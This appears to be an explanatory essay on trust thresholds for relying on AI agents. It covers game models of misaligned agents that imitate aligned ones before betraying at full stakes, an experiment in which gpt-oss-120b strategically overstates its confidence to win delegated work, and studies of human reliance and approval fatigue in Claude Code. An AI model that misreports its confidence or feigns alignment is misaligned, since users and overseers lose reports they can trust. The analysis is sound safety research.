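If the current stakes are 1, a bad worker with x = 30 gets 30 by betraying now. Waiting one round pays him 1 now and then 30 times the next stakes, discounted by about 10%. He therefore waits if the stakes will rise by more than 6.8% and betrays now if they will rise by less. For a bad worker with x = 11.5, the break-even growth rate is only 0.9%. He is more patient because immediate betrayal tempts him less.

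Suppose that the manager commits to a constant rate of growth until the stakes reach their maximum, which is 20 times the starting level. With these numbers, the results are:

| Growth per round | Bad workers who betray in round 1 | Belief after a cooperative first round | Rounds until full stakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9% | All | 1.00 | About 330 |
| 3% | 83% | 0.78 | About 100 |
| 6% | 30% | 0.47 | About 50 |
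| 7% | None | 0.38 | About 45 |

At 3%, most of the bad workers reveal themselves in the first round, and the manager's belief jumps from 0.38 to 0.78. It then stays there for about a hundred rounds, because the remaining bad workers are all patient enough to imitate good ones until the stakes stop rising. They then betray the manager at full stakes, which is how she identifies them.

She could expose all the bad workers by raising the stakes slowly enough, but she may not be able to keep to such a plan. If every bad worker betrays her in round 1, a worker who cooperates in that round must be good, so she has reason to go straight to full stakes. A bad worker who expects this will wait until round 2 to betray her. Hua and Watson therefore look for plans that she would never want to revise. As the rounds get shorter, these plans converge on a single path, in which the stakes start small and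 rise gradually to the maximum. Every bad worker betrays her at some point, the least patient first, and cooperation with good workers is possible however rare they are. If she could choose only between no trust and full trust, cooperation would be impossible when good workers were rare enough.

The result depends on the worker gaining something from small betrayals. An engineer who widens an agent's access month by month can expose misaligned agents that would take a small gain now. But an agent whose goals make only one large opportunity worth a betrayal will not act on any number of smaller ones.

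### The Confidence Game

An AI agent can also gain by misreporting how likely it is to succeed. In the game that Arghal and colleagues analyse, an agent tells the user how confident it is about each task. If she delegates the task, she pays the agent the same fee whether it succeeds or fails. An honest agent reports its true chance of success, while a strategic one reports whatever earns it the most in fees.

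In the version they used for their experiment, a finished task is worth 1 to the user. She can do it herself, which always works but takes 0.5 worth of effort, or delegate it for a fee of 0.1. Doing it herself leaves her with 0.5, so she should delegate only if the agent's chance of success is at least 0.6. The agent succeeds at easy tasks 85% of the time and at hard ones 15% of the time. For an able agent, 80% of tasks are easy, and for a less able one, 20% are. Only the agent knows whether a task is easy.

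The user now has two beliefs, one about the agent's honesty and one about its ability. If strategic agents always report high confidence, a high report comes either from an easy task or from a strategic agent bluffing about a hard one. Arghal and colleagues call the odds between these two sources the trust index:

trust index = chance of an easy task / chance that the agent is strategic and the task is hard

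The user should delegate on a high report if the index is at least

(0.6 − 0.15)/(0.85 − 0.6) = 1.8

Suppose she thinks the agent is 50% likely to be honest and 50% likely to be able. Half of its tasks are then easy, and a quarter are hard tasks handled by a strategic agent. The index is 0.5/0.25 = 2, so she delegates on a high report. If she thought the agent only 40% likely to be honest, the index would be 0.5/0.3 ≈ 1.67, and she would do the work herself.

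The trust threshold is therefore a line through pairs of beliefs:

| Belief that the agent is able | Belief in honesty at which she starts to delegate |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.80 |
| 0.3 | 0.66 |
| 0.5 | 0.44 |
| 0.7 | 0.09 |
| 0.9 | Any |

In the region below the line, called distrust, she never delegates, whatever the agent reports. In the region on or above it, called conditional trust, she delegates only when the agent reports high confidence, except in a smaller region inside it called blind trust. There, she is very sure of the agent's ability but not of its honesty. Strategic agents may then report low confidence on easy tasks so often that even a low report probably comes from an easy task, so she delegates whatever they report.

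Honest reporting by every agent is never an equilibrium, because some agent could always do better by changing its report. If the user believed every report, she would take each report of high confidence as proof that the task was easy and attribute any failure to the 15% chance of failing on an easy task. A strategic agent with a hard task could then report high confidence, collect the fee and fail without harming its reputation.

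### How reputation limits bluffing

The game has two rounds, and the second represents everything that comes later. In the second round, a strategic agent no longer has a reason to protect its reputation, so it bluffs whenever bluffing would get it the work. In the first round, it weighs the current fee against how a failure would change the user's beliefs.

If strategic agents always bluff, a high report followed by a failure leads the user with even beliefs to stop delegating. Her belief in the agent's honesty falls from 0.5 to 0.13, and the trust index falls from 2 to 0.76. A high report followed by a success raises her belief in the agent's ability to 0.75 but lowers her belief in its honesty to 0.46, because a strategic agent is more likely than an honest one to have sent a high report. The index rises to 3.2, and she delegates again.

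Arghal and colleagues call such a reputation fragile because one failure destroys it. A bluff on a hard task fails 85% of the time, so bluffing is certain to be worthwhile only if the agent values the current fee at more than 85% of the next one. A more patient agent bluffs on some hard tasks but not all. It can't stop altogether, since the user would then attribute failures to bad luck and a bluff would no longer put its reputation at risk. With even beliefs, their formula gives a bluffing rate of about 65%. Making the agent more patient doesn't lower this rate and changes only how readily the user trusts it in the second round.

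If the user starts with beliefs of 0.9 in both the agent's honesty and its ability, the agent's reputation is robust, meaning she would still delegate to it after a failure. A strategic agent therefore bluffs on every hard task, however patient it is. A good reputation thus protects the user less than she might expect, because the agent has less to lose by lying to her. In a third, "exposed" region, the agent loses her trust after a high report whatever the outcome, and it always bluffs only if it values the current fee above the next one.

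An agent can also hide evidence by reporting low confidence, because the user sees no result from the agent when she does the work herself. A strategic agent will do this on an easy task only if the user treats a low report at least as favourably as a high one. That can happen in equilibrium only if she thinks honest agents are a minority.

### A language model in the agent's place

Arghal and colleagues then gave the agent's role to gpt-oss-120b, a language model that OpenAI released in 2025. They told the model that it was a strategic, able agent, stated its true chance of success, and asked it to choose the report that would maximise its payoff. They collected about 4,000 reports across 100 combinations of the user's beliefs and the weight on the first round.

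The model claimed high confidence on 56% of the hard tasks, which it had identified as ones it would probably fail, and on 98% of the easy ones. It was therefore only 1.76 times as likely to claim high confidence on an easy task as on a hard one. If a user initially thought a task was equally likely to be easy or hard, a claim of high confidence would raise the probability they assigned to it being easy from 0.5 to just 0.64.

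The model bluffed less than the theory predicts. Where the only equilibrium was to bluff every time, it bluffed 72% of the time. In cases where the user was certain to delegate after a high report, the model put the chance that she would at 68% on average. Its choices did fit its own estimates, though. When the payoffs it wrote down for the two reports differed, it chose the report with the higher payoff 95% of the time.

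Arghal and colleagues tested whether the effect would hold on real problems by asking the model multiple-choice mathematics questions, once outside the game and once within it. This time the model had to judge its own chances.

| | Asked plainly | Asked in the game |
|---|---|---|
| Average stated confidence | 82% | 86% |
| Answers that were right | 73% | 67% |
| Right answers among those with confidence of at least 90% | 87% | 74% |

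Its confidence also became a poorer guide to which answers were right. In plain questioning, it was on average 28.5 percentage points more confident when right than when wrong, compared with 13.9 points in the game. Arghal and colleagues couldn't explain why accuracy fell, so some of the extra overconfidence may come from the longer prompt or another feature of the setup.

### What the bluffing costs the user

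The user is 0.25 better off delegating an easy task than doing it herself, and 0.45 worse off delegating a hard one. With an honest agent, she could delegate only the easy tasks. Arghal and colleagues measure the harm as a share of what she would gain from such an agent. A naive user, who believes every report, loses 68% of that gain on average.

A user who knows how the agent bluffs can avoid bad tasks by being more sceptical, but this recovers only 29% of the loss. She can't recover the other 71% because the reports no longer contain the information she would need to tell which tasks were easy. Among users who start with a 0.9 belief that the agent is honest, the unrecoverable share is 95%.

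If every agent is strategic, a naive user should delegate only if more than 64% of them are able. At that share, about 59% of tasks are easy, and her gains on those balance her losses on the hard ones. If no agent is able, she loses more than five times what she would have gained from honest agents. If all agents are able, she still loses 36% of the possible gain, since even an able agent has hard tasks to bluff about.

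A user can also be too sceptical. Once more than 73% of strategic agents are able, the naive user does better than one who understands the bluffing but underestimates how many agents are able. Knowing the AI's strategy reliably helps a user only if her other beliefs are roughly correct.

These figures depend on several assumptions and on the wording of the prompt. The experiment measured only the first round. The calculation assumes that strategic agents bluff on every hard task in the second round, where about two-thirds of the naive user's loss falls. It also assumes that the user is short-sighted, so she never delegates just to learn about the agent. Across the prompts for which Arghal and colleagues report a rate, the model bluffed on 56% to 86% of hard tasks, and the naive user's loss ranged from 68% to 85%. The headline figures come from the prompt with the least bluffing.

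### Do present AI systems plan this way?

One objection is that an AI has to plan across many rounds to win trust and then exploit it, and present systems may not do so. The experiment gives this objection some support. Arghal and colleagues told gpt-oss-120b to be strategic, explained the payoffs, and made it write down what it expected to earn in each round before choosing. Even with this help planning, the model treated failure as a risk to its reputation in cases where failure couldn't have harmed it. When they asked only for the report, its bluffing hardly changed with the user's beliefs. These results don't show that a model would bluff without such instructions, and they come from only one model. Newer models may plan better.

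The reply is reassuring about long imitation, because a misaligned AI that can't plan ahead will take small gains early and reveal itself while the stakes are low. It doesn't help with confidence reports. In the Confidence Game, an agent that cares only about the current fee bluffs on every hard task whenever a high report would get it the work. An agent holds back only if it also cares about the future.

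An AI may overstate its confidence without planning to. Arghal and colleagues cite research in which training on people's feedback led models to flatter or manipulate users, although nobody had designed them to. Training that rewards an AI for being used could similarly produce overconfident reports without the AI forecasting anything. In the mathematics test, gpt-oss-120b was already overconfident by about 10 percentage points before it was told about a game.

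Good results can't rule out a misaligned AI that is imitating an aligned one, so they can justify relying on an AI at a high cutoff only if the person is also nearly certain that a misaligned AI wouldn't imitate. Someone who starts with a belief of 0.5 that the AI is aligned, and is 90% sure that a misaligned AI wouldn't imitate, can't get above about 0.91 however many good results they see.

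## How people decide in experiments and in use

The cutoff described so far is the calculated point at which a person should start relying on an AI. Since the early 1990s, psychologists have also studied when people actually hand work over to machines. Some of the first experiments used simulated factories.

### Operators of a pasteurisation plant

In Lee's (1992) *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, operators ran a simulated pasteurisation plant. They could leave each of three automatic controllers on or take over by hand, and they rated their trust in the controllers and their confidence in their own manual control. These two ratings, together with each operator's general bias, accounted for 61% to 87% of the variation in how much operators used the controllers. Operators also checked a controller more often when they distrusted it.

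Lee and his supervisor, Neville Moray, published an article with the same title in 1994. Gao and Lee (2006) describe its main result in *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation*. Operators tended to use automatic control when their trust exceeded their self-confidence, and manual control when their self-confidence was higher. They seldom used automation for only part of a trial. Comparing trust with self-confidence is close to the break-even rule, which compares relying on the machine with what the person could achieve without it.

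Gao and Lee added two things to the comparison. One is inertia, because trust takes time to catch up with what the operator sees:

new trust = (1 − s) × old trust + s × perceived ability of the automation

Self-confidence follows the same rule, with the operator's perceived ability in place of the automation's. With s set at 0.5, trust closes half of the gap in each round, apart from some random variation.

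The other addition is a margin, θ. The operator switches to automatic control only when her trust exceeds her self-confidence by more than θ, and to manual control only when her self-confidence exceeds her trust by more than θ. Otherwise, she stays in her current mode.

Suppose θ is 0.27, her self-confidence stays at 0.6, and she fully trusts the controller at first. Its perceived ability then drops from 1 to 0.2. Leaving out the random variation, her trust falls to 0.6, then 0.4, then 0.3, and she takes over in the third round. If the controller then recovers completely, her trust rises to 0.65, 0.83 and 0.91, and she switches back in the third round of the recovery. Without the margin, she would have taken over in the second round and returned to automatic control as soon as her trust began to recover.

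The margin works like the gap between a cutoff for starting to rely on an AI and a lower one for stopping. Gao and Lee needed it to reproduce the behaviour of 24 people who had run the plant for 38 trials, with faults in either the automatic or the manual controls. With a margin (θ) of 0.27, the model accounted for 74% to 79% of the variation in how much people used automation. Gao and Lee tried other values in one of the four conditions. Without a margin, the simulated operators switched constantly and that figure fell to 6%. With a margin of 0.7, they never changed their first choice and it fell to 4%.

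Gao and Lee chose the margin to fit the data and warn that a good fit is not a sufficient test of a model. Still, without some kind of threshold, it is hard to explain why some operators spent nearly all of a trial in one mode or the other.

In further simulations, operators returned to repaired automation sooner if they could watch it while working by hand. If they could judge it only by using it, many stayed with manual control, like the manager in the earlier example who never gives the AI negotiator another chance. Gao and Lee suggest that this difference may explain why some experiments found a quick return to repaired automation and others found that trust never fully recovered.

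### Rejecting, checking and delegating

A plant operator chooses between two modes, while the simple model with checking has three choices and two cutoffs. Chiatti, Matteucci and Schiaffonati (2026), in *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI*, offered people all three. Their 56 participants, mostly computer science students in Milan, watched short videos and answered a question about the order of events in each. They then saw an answer that they believed came from an AI, rated their trust from 0 to 4, and chose how they would use the AI on a similar task. Each person did this seven times:

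| Trust rating | Number of choices | Reject the AI | Use it and check | Delegate fully |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 51 | 59% | 39% | 2% |
| 2 | 122 | 46% | 52% | 2% |
| 3 | 153 | 17% | 71% | 12% |
| 4 | 64 | 0% | 58% | 42% |

As trust rises, people move from rejecting the AI to checking it and then to delegating fully, which is the order the two cutoffs predict. But the change is gradual, and most people would still check the AI even at the highest rating.

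A gradual change across a group can hide sharp changes in individuals. If one person starts to delegate at a trust rating of 3 and another at 4, the average rises smoothly even though each has a definite cutoff. Two of Chiatti and colleagues' estimates are consistent with this. When a participant's trust was one point above her own average, her odds of choosing a less cautious option were about 15 times higher. People also differed widely in how readily they delegated at the same level of trust, and a difference of one standard deviation between them had the same effect as about 1.6 points of trust.

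By the same estimates, people would use the AI with checks across a wide range of trust. A person just willing to do so would need about three more points of trust, on a scale that spans only four, to be equally willing to delegate fully. Many participants could therefore never have reached the cutoff for full delegation.

The wide band may be partly due to the question, which asked participants what they would do on a future task, so choosing to check took no effort. In the simple model, the reliance cutoff approaches 1 as the effort of checking approaches 0. People who actually had to rewatch every video would probably delegate sooner.

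In a study by Chiatti and colleagues, the odds of choosing a less cautious option rose by about 22% with each task, with trust held constant. This is harder to reconcile with a fixed cutoff, because participants became more willing to delegate at the same level of reported trust, as if their cutoffs were falling. Chiatti and colleagues call the finding exploratory because the study could not separate learning from fatigue, habit or growing familiarity with the system.

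### Learning at half the ideal rate

A person with a fixed cutoff will start relying on an AI late if she is slow to learn how reliable it is. Biswas and colleagues measured how fast people learn in an experiment with 240 American adults. Each participant did ten grammar questions, ten travel-planning tasks and ten questions about images, in one of six orders. The same simulated AI was available throughout, and its scripted answers were right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on images.

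In each round, the participant either answered herself or let the AI answer. Either way, she then saw the AI's answer and the correct one, and estimated the chance that the AI would be right next time. This makes the experiment unusually close to the running example, in which the person also sees every result.

How far a person should revise her initial belief depends on how firmly she holds it. Biswas and colleagues therefore asked participants in advance how their estimate would change after one right answer and after one wrong answer. They used the replies to work out how many imagined past results each starting belief was equivalent to, then calculated how far Bayes' rule would move the estimate. Participants revised their estimates in the right direction, but only about 52% as far as Bayes' rule required. The figure was between 47% and 49% when the analysis also included people whose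 replies had been less consistent.

In the running example, a person who learns at half the ideal rate adds only half of each result's weight to the running total. A good result then multiplies the odds that the AI is aligned by the square root of 3, or about 1.7, and a bad one divides them by about 2.6.

| From a prior of 0.5 to a cutoff of 0.99 | Ideal rate | Half rate |
|---|---|---|
| Unbroken good results needed | 5 | 9 |
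| Average rounds with an aligned AI | 6.6 | 12.4 |
| Upper limit on false trust | 1% | 0.01% |

A person who learns at half the ideal rate takes roughly twice as long to start relying on the system, but she is also much less likely to trust it wrongly. If she starts from even odds, then by the time she feels 99% sure, the record justifies odds of 99 squared, or about 9,800 to 1. She therefore behaves like an ideal learner with a cutoff of 0.9999.

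Slow learning is more dangerous for an optimist. Suppose someone starts with a belief of 0.8, has a cutoff of 0.4 and can't check the AI's work. One bad result should lower her belief to 0.36, and she should stop using the AI. If she learns at half that rate, her belief falls only to 0.60, and she keeps using it until a second bad result.

The doubling may be an underestimate. Biswas and colleagues measured beliefs about accuracy and compared each revision with the one an ideal reasoner would make at that point, given the same record. A person whose revisions were always half that size would never get more than halfway to the ideal reasoner's estimate. If she started at 50% with an AI that is right 90% of the time, her estimate would level off around 70%, so she would never rely on the AI if her threshold were 80%. The experiment had only ten rounds per task, too few to show whether people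 eventually catch up.

### Trust in the AI and confidence in oneself

Biswas and colleagues also tested the comparison that Lee and Moray had found in plant operators. They estimated how belief in the AI's accuracy and confidence in one's own ability each affected the choice to delegate, holding the other constant. A 10-percentage-point rise in belief in the AI's accuracy raised the odds of delegating by about 21%, while the same rise in self-confidence lowered them by about 14%.

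They conclude that people's beliefs about the AI's accuracy influence reliance more than their beliefs about their own, but the gap between the two effects is small compared with the uncertainty in the estimates. Someone who wants the right answer and doesn't mind who gives it should care only about the difference between the AI's accuracy and her own, so the two effects should be equal and opposite. The results are roughly consistent with that.

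These results are less consistent with a sharp cutoff that everyone shares. Going from certainty that the AI will be wrong to certainty that it will be right multiplied the odds of delegating by only about 7, which is the difference between delegating 28% of the time and 72% of the time. Differences between people could flatten the curve this way, as they do in the Milan study, and so could guesswork, boredom or a wish to try the questions oneself. The experiment shows that people delegate more when they are more confident the AI will be right, as a cutoff predicts, but it doesn't show where any one person's cutoff lies.

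### Beliefs that follow the AI to a new task

Participants in the same experiment carried some of their belief about the AI from one task to the next. If someone's belief was 10 points higher at the end of one task, it was about 3 points higher at the start of the next (4 in a simpler analysis). The AI's accuracy on the earlier task had no separate effect once Biswas and colleagues accounted for the participant's belief.

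Suppose one person finishes the image questions with a belief of 90% and another finishes the grammar questions with a belief of 30%. On a new task, the first person's belief would start about 18 points higher. Now suppose their beliefs that an AI is aligned differed by the same amount, say 0.59 and 0.41. If an aligned AI succeeds 90% of the time and a misaligned one 30%, a single good result would more than close the gap for the less trusting person. If the misaligned AI succeeds 85% of the time, closing the gap would take about 13 good results.

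Biswas and colleagues treat any carry-over of beliefs from one task to another as a departure from rational updating. That seems too strict for real systems, since a model that does well on one kind of task is often better than average on others. The case for carry-over is even stronger for alignment, because if the AI's goals are the same across tasks, evidence about them from one task should count in full on the next. It would be a mistake to carry over beliefs about skill in the same way, since an engineer who has watched an agent write good endpoints has learned little about whether it can design a database.

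Participants who were generally more willing to trust automation also had a higher starting belief, before they had seen the AI do anything. It was about 8 points higher for each additional point on a five-point scale of that willingness.

### Before and after seeing the answer

In these experiments, people decided whether to use an AI for a task before they knew what it would do. Many other studies show people the AI's answer and ask whether they accept it. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) ran two quiz tournaments and observed the same people making both kinds of decision. Over 24 games, 23 experienced players formed teams and chose AI teammates from a pool of 16.

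In the first kind of question, any player, including the AIs, could interrupt with an answer. A right answer earned 10 points, while a wrong one usually lost 5 and barred the rest of the team from answering. Teams couldn't review an AI's answer before the AI gave it, but they could mute the AI for the rest of the game. In the second kind, the humans first agreed on an answer, then saw the answers of two AIs, with explanations and confidence scores, and settled on a final answer. A muted AI still took part in these questions, so a team could stop relying on an AI in the first kind and still consult it in the second.

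Teams' decisions to mute an AI depended mostly on its recent accuracy, as they would if teams used a belief cutoff. Eight of the nine teams scored higher on average than Gor and colleagues estimate those teams would have if they had never muted their AIs. Together, the teams achieved 79% of the gain possible with advance knowledge of how every AI would perform.

Judged in hindsight, 73% of muting decisions came too late, 18% too early and 9% at the best moment. The late decisions are weak evidence that the teams' cutoffs were wrong. A team that learns from results has to see some wrong answers before it mutes an AI, so even a perfectly chosen cutoff would often look late in hindsight. The early decisions are stronger evidence, because they came almost 10 questions too soon on average in 20-question games.

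Once the teams could see an answer, they rarely considered the AI's reputation. An observer coded the reasons they gave when revising their answers. Agreement between the AIs was the reason in 55% of decisions, the players' own knowledge in 35%, and an AI's reputation in 2%. Belief about the AI mattered most when the team had to commit without seeing the AI's answer.

Studies of how often people accept an AI's advice are a poor guide to the trust threshold, because a person may accept nearly every suggestion after reading each one and finding it sound. The teams adopted an AI's answer 96% of the time when they had no answer of their own or weren't confident in the one they had, but they read the explanations first.

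Teams sometimes made mistakes even after reading the AIs' answers. When a team was wrong and one of the AIs agreed with it, the team failed to adopt the other AI's correct answer 64.5% of the time. But with practice, teams got better at picking the right AI when the two disagreed, going from 27% of cases to 75% over the tournament.

### Visible errors and first impressions

Early in one question, an AI teammate interrupted with the answer "Willy Wonka" and a stated confidence of 90%. The right answer was Christ, and the team immediately asked to mute the AI.

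Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) coined the term "algorithm aversion" for people's tendency to avoid algorithms after seeing them make mistakes. According to Biswas and colleagues' summary of the finding, a few visible errors can reduce trust more than Bayes' rule justifies, and people then reject algorithms that outperform them.

This may be consistent with the evidence that people learn too slowly. A strong reaction to an error isn't always an overreaction. In the running example, one failure should cancel nearly two successes, and it should cancel more when misaligned AIs succeed almost as often as aligned ones. An absurd mistake may also be more informative than an ordinary one, since a good system would rarely make it. Biswas and colleagues estimated a single learning rate for successes and failures, so their estimate could average a strong response to errors with a weak one to successes.

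The Milan study offers some evidence that an AI's errors affect people's caution as well as their trust. Chiatti and colleagues planted mistakes in the answers that 13 of their participants saw. At the same level of reported trust, these participants' odds of choosing a less cautious option were about 83% lower than the others'. Seeing the AI fail may have made the consequences of failure more vivid, raising the cutoff for relying on the AI as well as lowering belief in it. With so few participants, the true effect could be much smaller.

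Distrust can also spread to other systems. Biswas and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Richardson, Sachin and Schecter in which poor performance by one algorithm made people less willing to use unrelated ones. In a 2025 study by Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, people who saw one AI behave harmfully extended their distrust to AIs in general, more strongly than they did with humans.

Early errors have the most lasting effect when the decision is hard to reverse, as muting was. Gor and colleagues suggest that early drops in accuracy explain why some teams gave up on an AI too soon.

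### What users of Claude Code do

Records of real use avoid the problem of hypothetical choices. In the study of Claude Code described earlier, the share of sessions with fully automatic approval rose from about 20% among new users to over 40% by around 750 sessions, though experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. Anthropic interprets the gradual rise as "a steady accumulation of trust".

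In threshold terms, more and more users may have passed the cutoff for approving actions without checking each one. But a curve averaged over many users can't show whether each user switched at a definite point, and several other explanations would also fit the curve.

#### Settings and self-selection

When the study appeared, Claude Code by default asked for approval of every command and file change, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (March 2026). Some users may have wanted more automation from the start and taken a while to find the setting. Anthropic acknowledges that part of the rise may reflect users configuring the product to match preferences they already had.

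In August 2026, Anthropic changed the default on most of its subscription plans to "auto mode", in which an automated classifier reviews the agent's actions. Users on these plans no longer approve each action unless they choose to, so their setting is now weak evidence of how reliable they believe the agent is.

Self-selection could produce the whole increase without any user changing their behaviour or coming to trust the agent more. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 new users always approve automatically and the other 800 never do. If 15% of the first group and 5% of the second keep using the product for 750 sessions, 30 of the remaining 70 users approve automatically, and their share has risen from 20% to 43%.

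The users at the far end of the curve are unusual. This part of the data includes only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published the results in February 2026, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions must have averaged about five a day or more.

#### Better models

Users may also approve more because the agent has improved. Anthropic's main evidence that this isn't the only cause is the steady growth of the longest turns, the stretches in which the agent works without returning to the user. Anthropic reports that the 99.9th percentile of turn length nearly doubled between October 2025 and January 2026, from under 25 minutes to over 45. As The Decoder explains the argument, turn length should have jumped with each new model if better models were the only cause.

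The argument would be stronger if people learned quickly. If users revise their beliefs at half the ideal rate, they would change how they use the model gradually, even if it improved suddenly. The longest turns also come from a small minority of ambitious tasks, and the median turn stayed at around 45 seconds throughout.

#### Approval fatigue

Users may stop checking because they are tired of it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people who repeatedly have to click "approve" stop paying close attention to what they are approving.

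The usual evidence for approval fatigue is the share of permission requests that users approve. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* reports 93%, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, from August 2026, reports 97%. Neither figure shows fatigue by itself. If 97% of requests are for safe, routine commands, a perfectly attentive user will approve 97% of all requests, and Anthropic agrees that most requests are probably safe and routine.

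How people respond to dangerous requests is a better test. In an Anthropic test described on the website Hyrax, people stopped 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%). They stopped about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automated classifier stopped 89%. Anthropic was making the case for its classifier, so an independent replication would be valuable.

Reviewers miss many more dangerous commands as a session goes on, which looks more like fatigue than growing trust. If a reviewer thinks that a misaligned agent would do something dangerous once in 1,000 commands, seeing 50 safe ones should produce only a 5% increase in her odds that the agent is aligned, which is far too little to justify missing so many more.

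Fatigue can also change the cutoff itself, because a tired person's checks catch fewer bad results. In the running example, if a check that costs 0.5 catches less than about 42% of bad results, checking is never the best choice, and the reliance cutoff falls from 0.75 to 0.4. A reviewer who catches 13.6% might be right to stop reviewing, even though she trusts the agent no more than before. She needs a better check, such as one done by a classifier or a rested colleague.

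#### Telling trust from habit

To find a person's cutoff, a researcher would need that person's history, including the results they saw before changing the setting and what they did after a failure. Unlike someone who approves out of habit, a person with a belief cutoff should return to checking after a serious failure and check more carefully when the possible loss is larger.

There is one hint in the available data that users still adjust their checking to the stakes. According to Hyrax, the people who approve 97% of individual requests reject 39% of the plans that the agent proposes before it starts work. A plan is easier to judge than a long series of commands, and a bad plan wastes more of the user's time. But users may also reject a plan just because they want something different, so the rejection rate doesn't measure how much they trust the agent to carry out the plans they accept.
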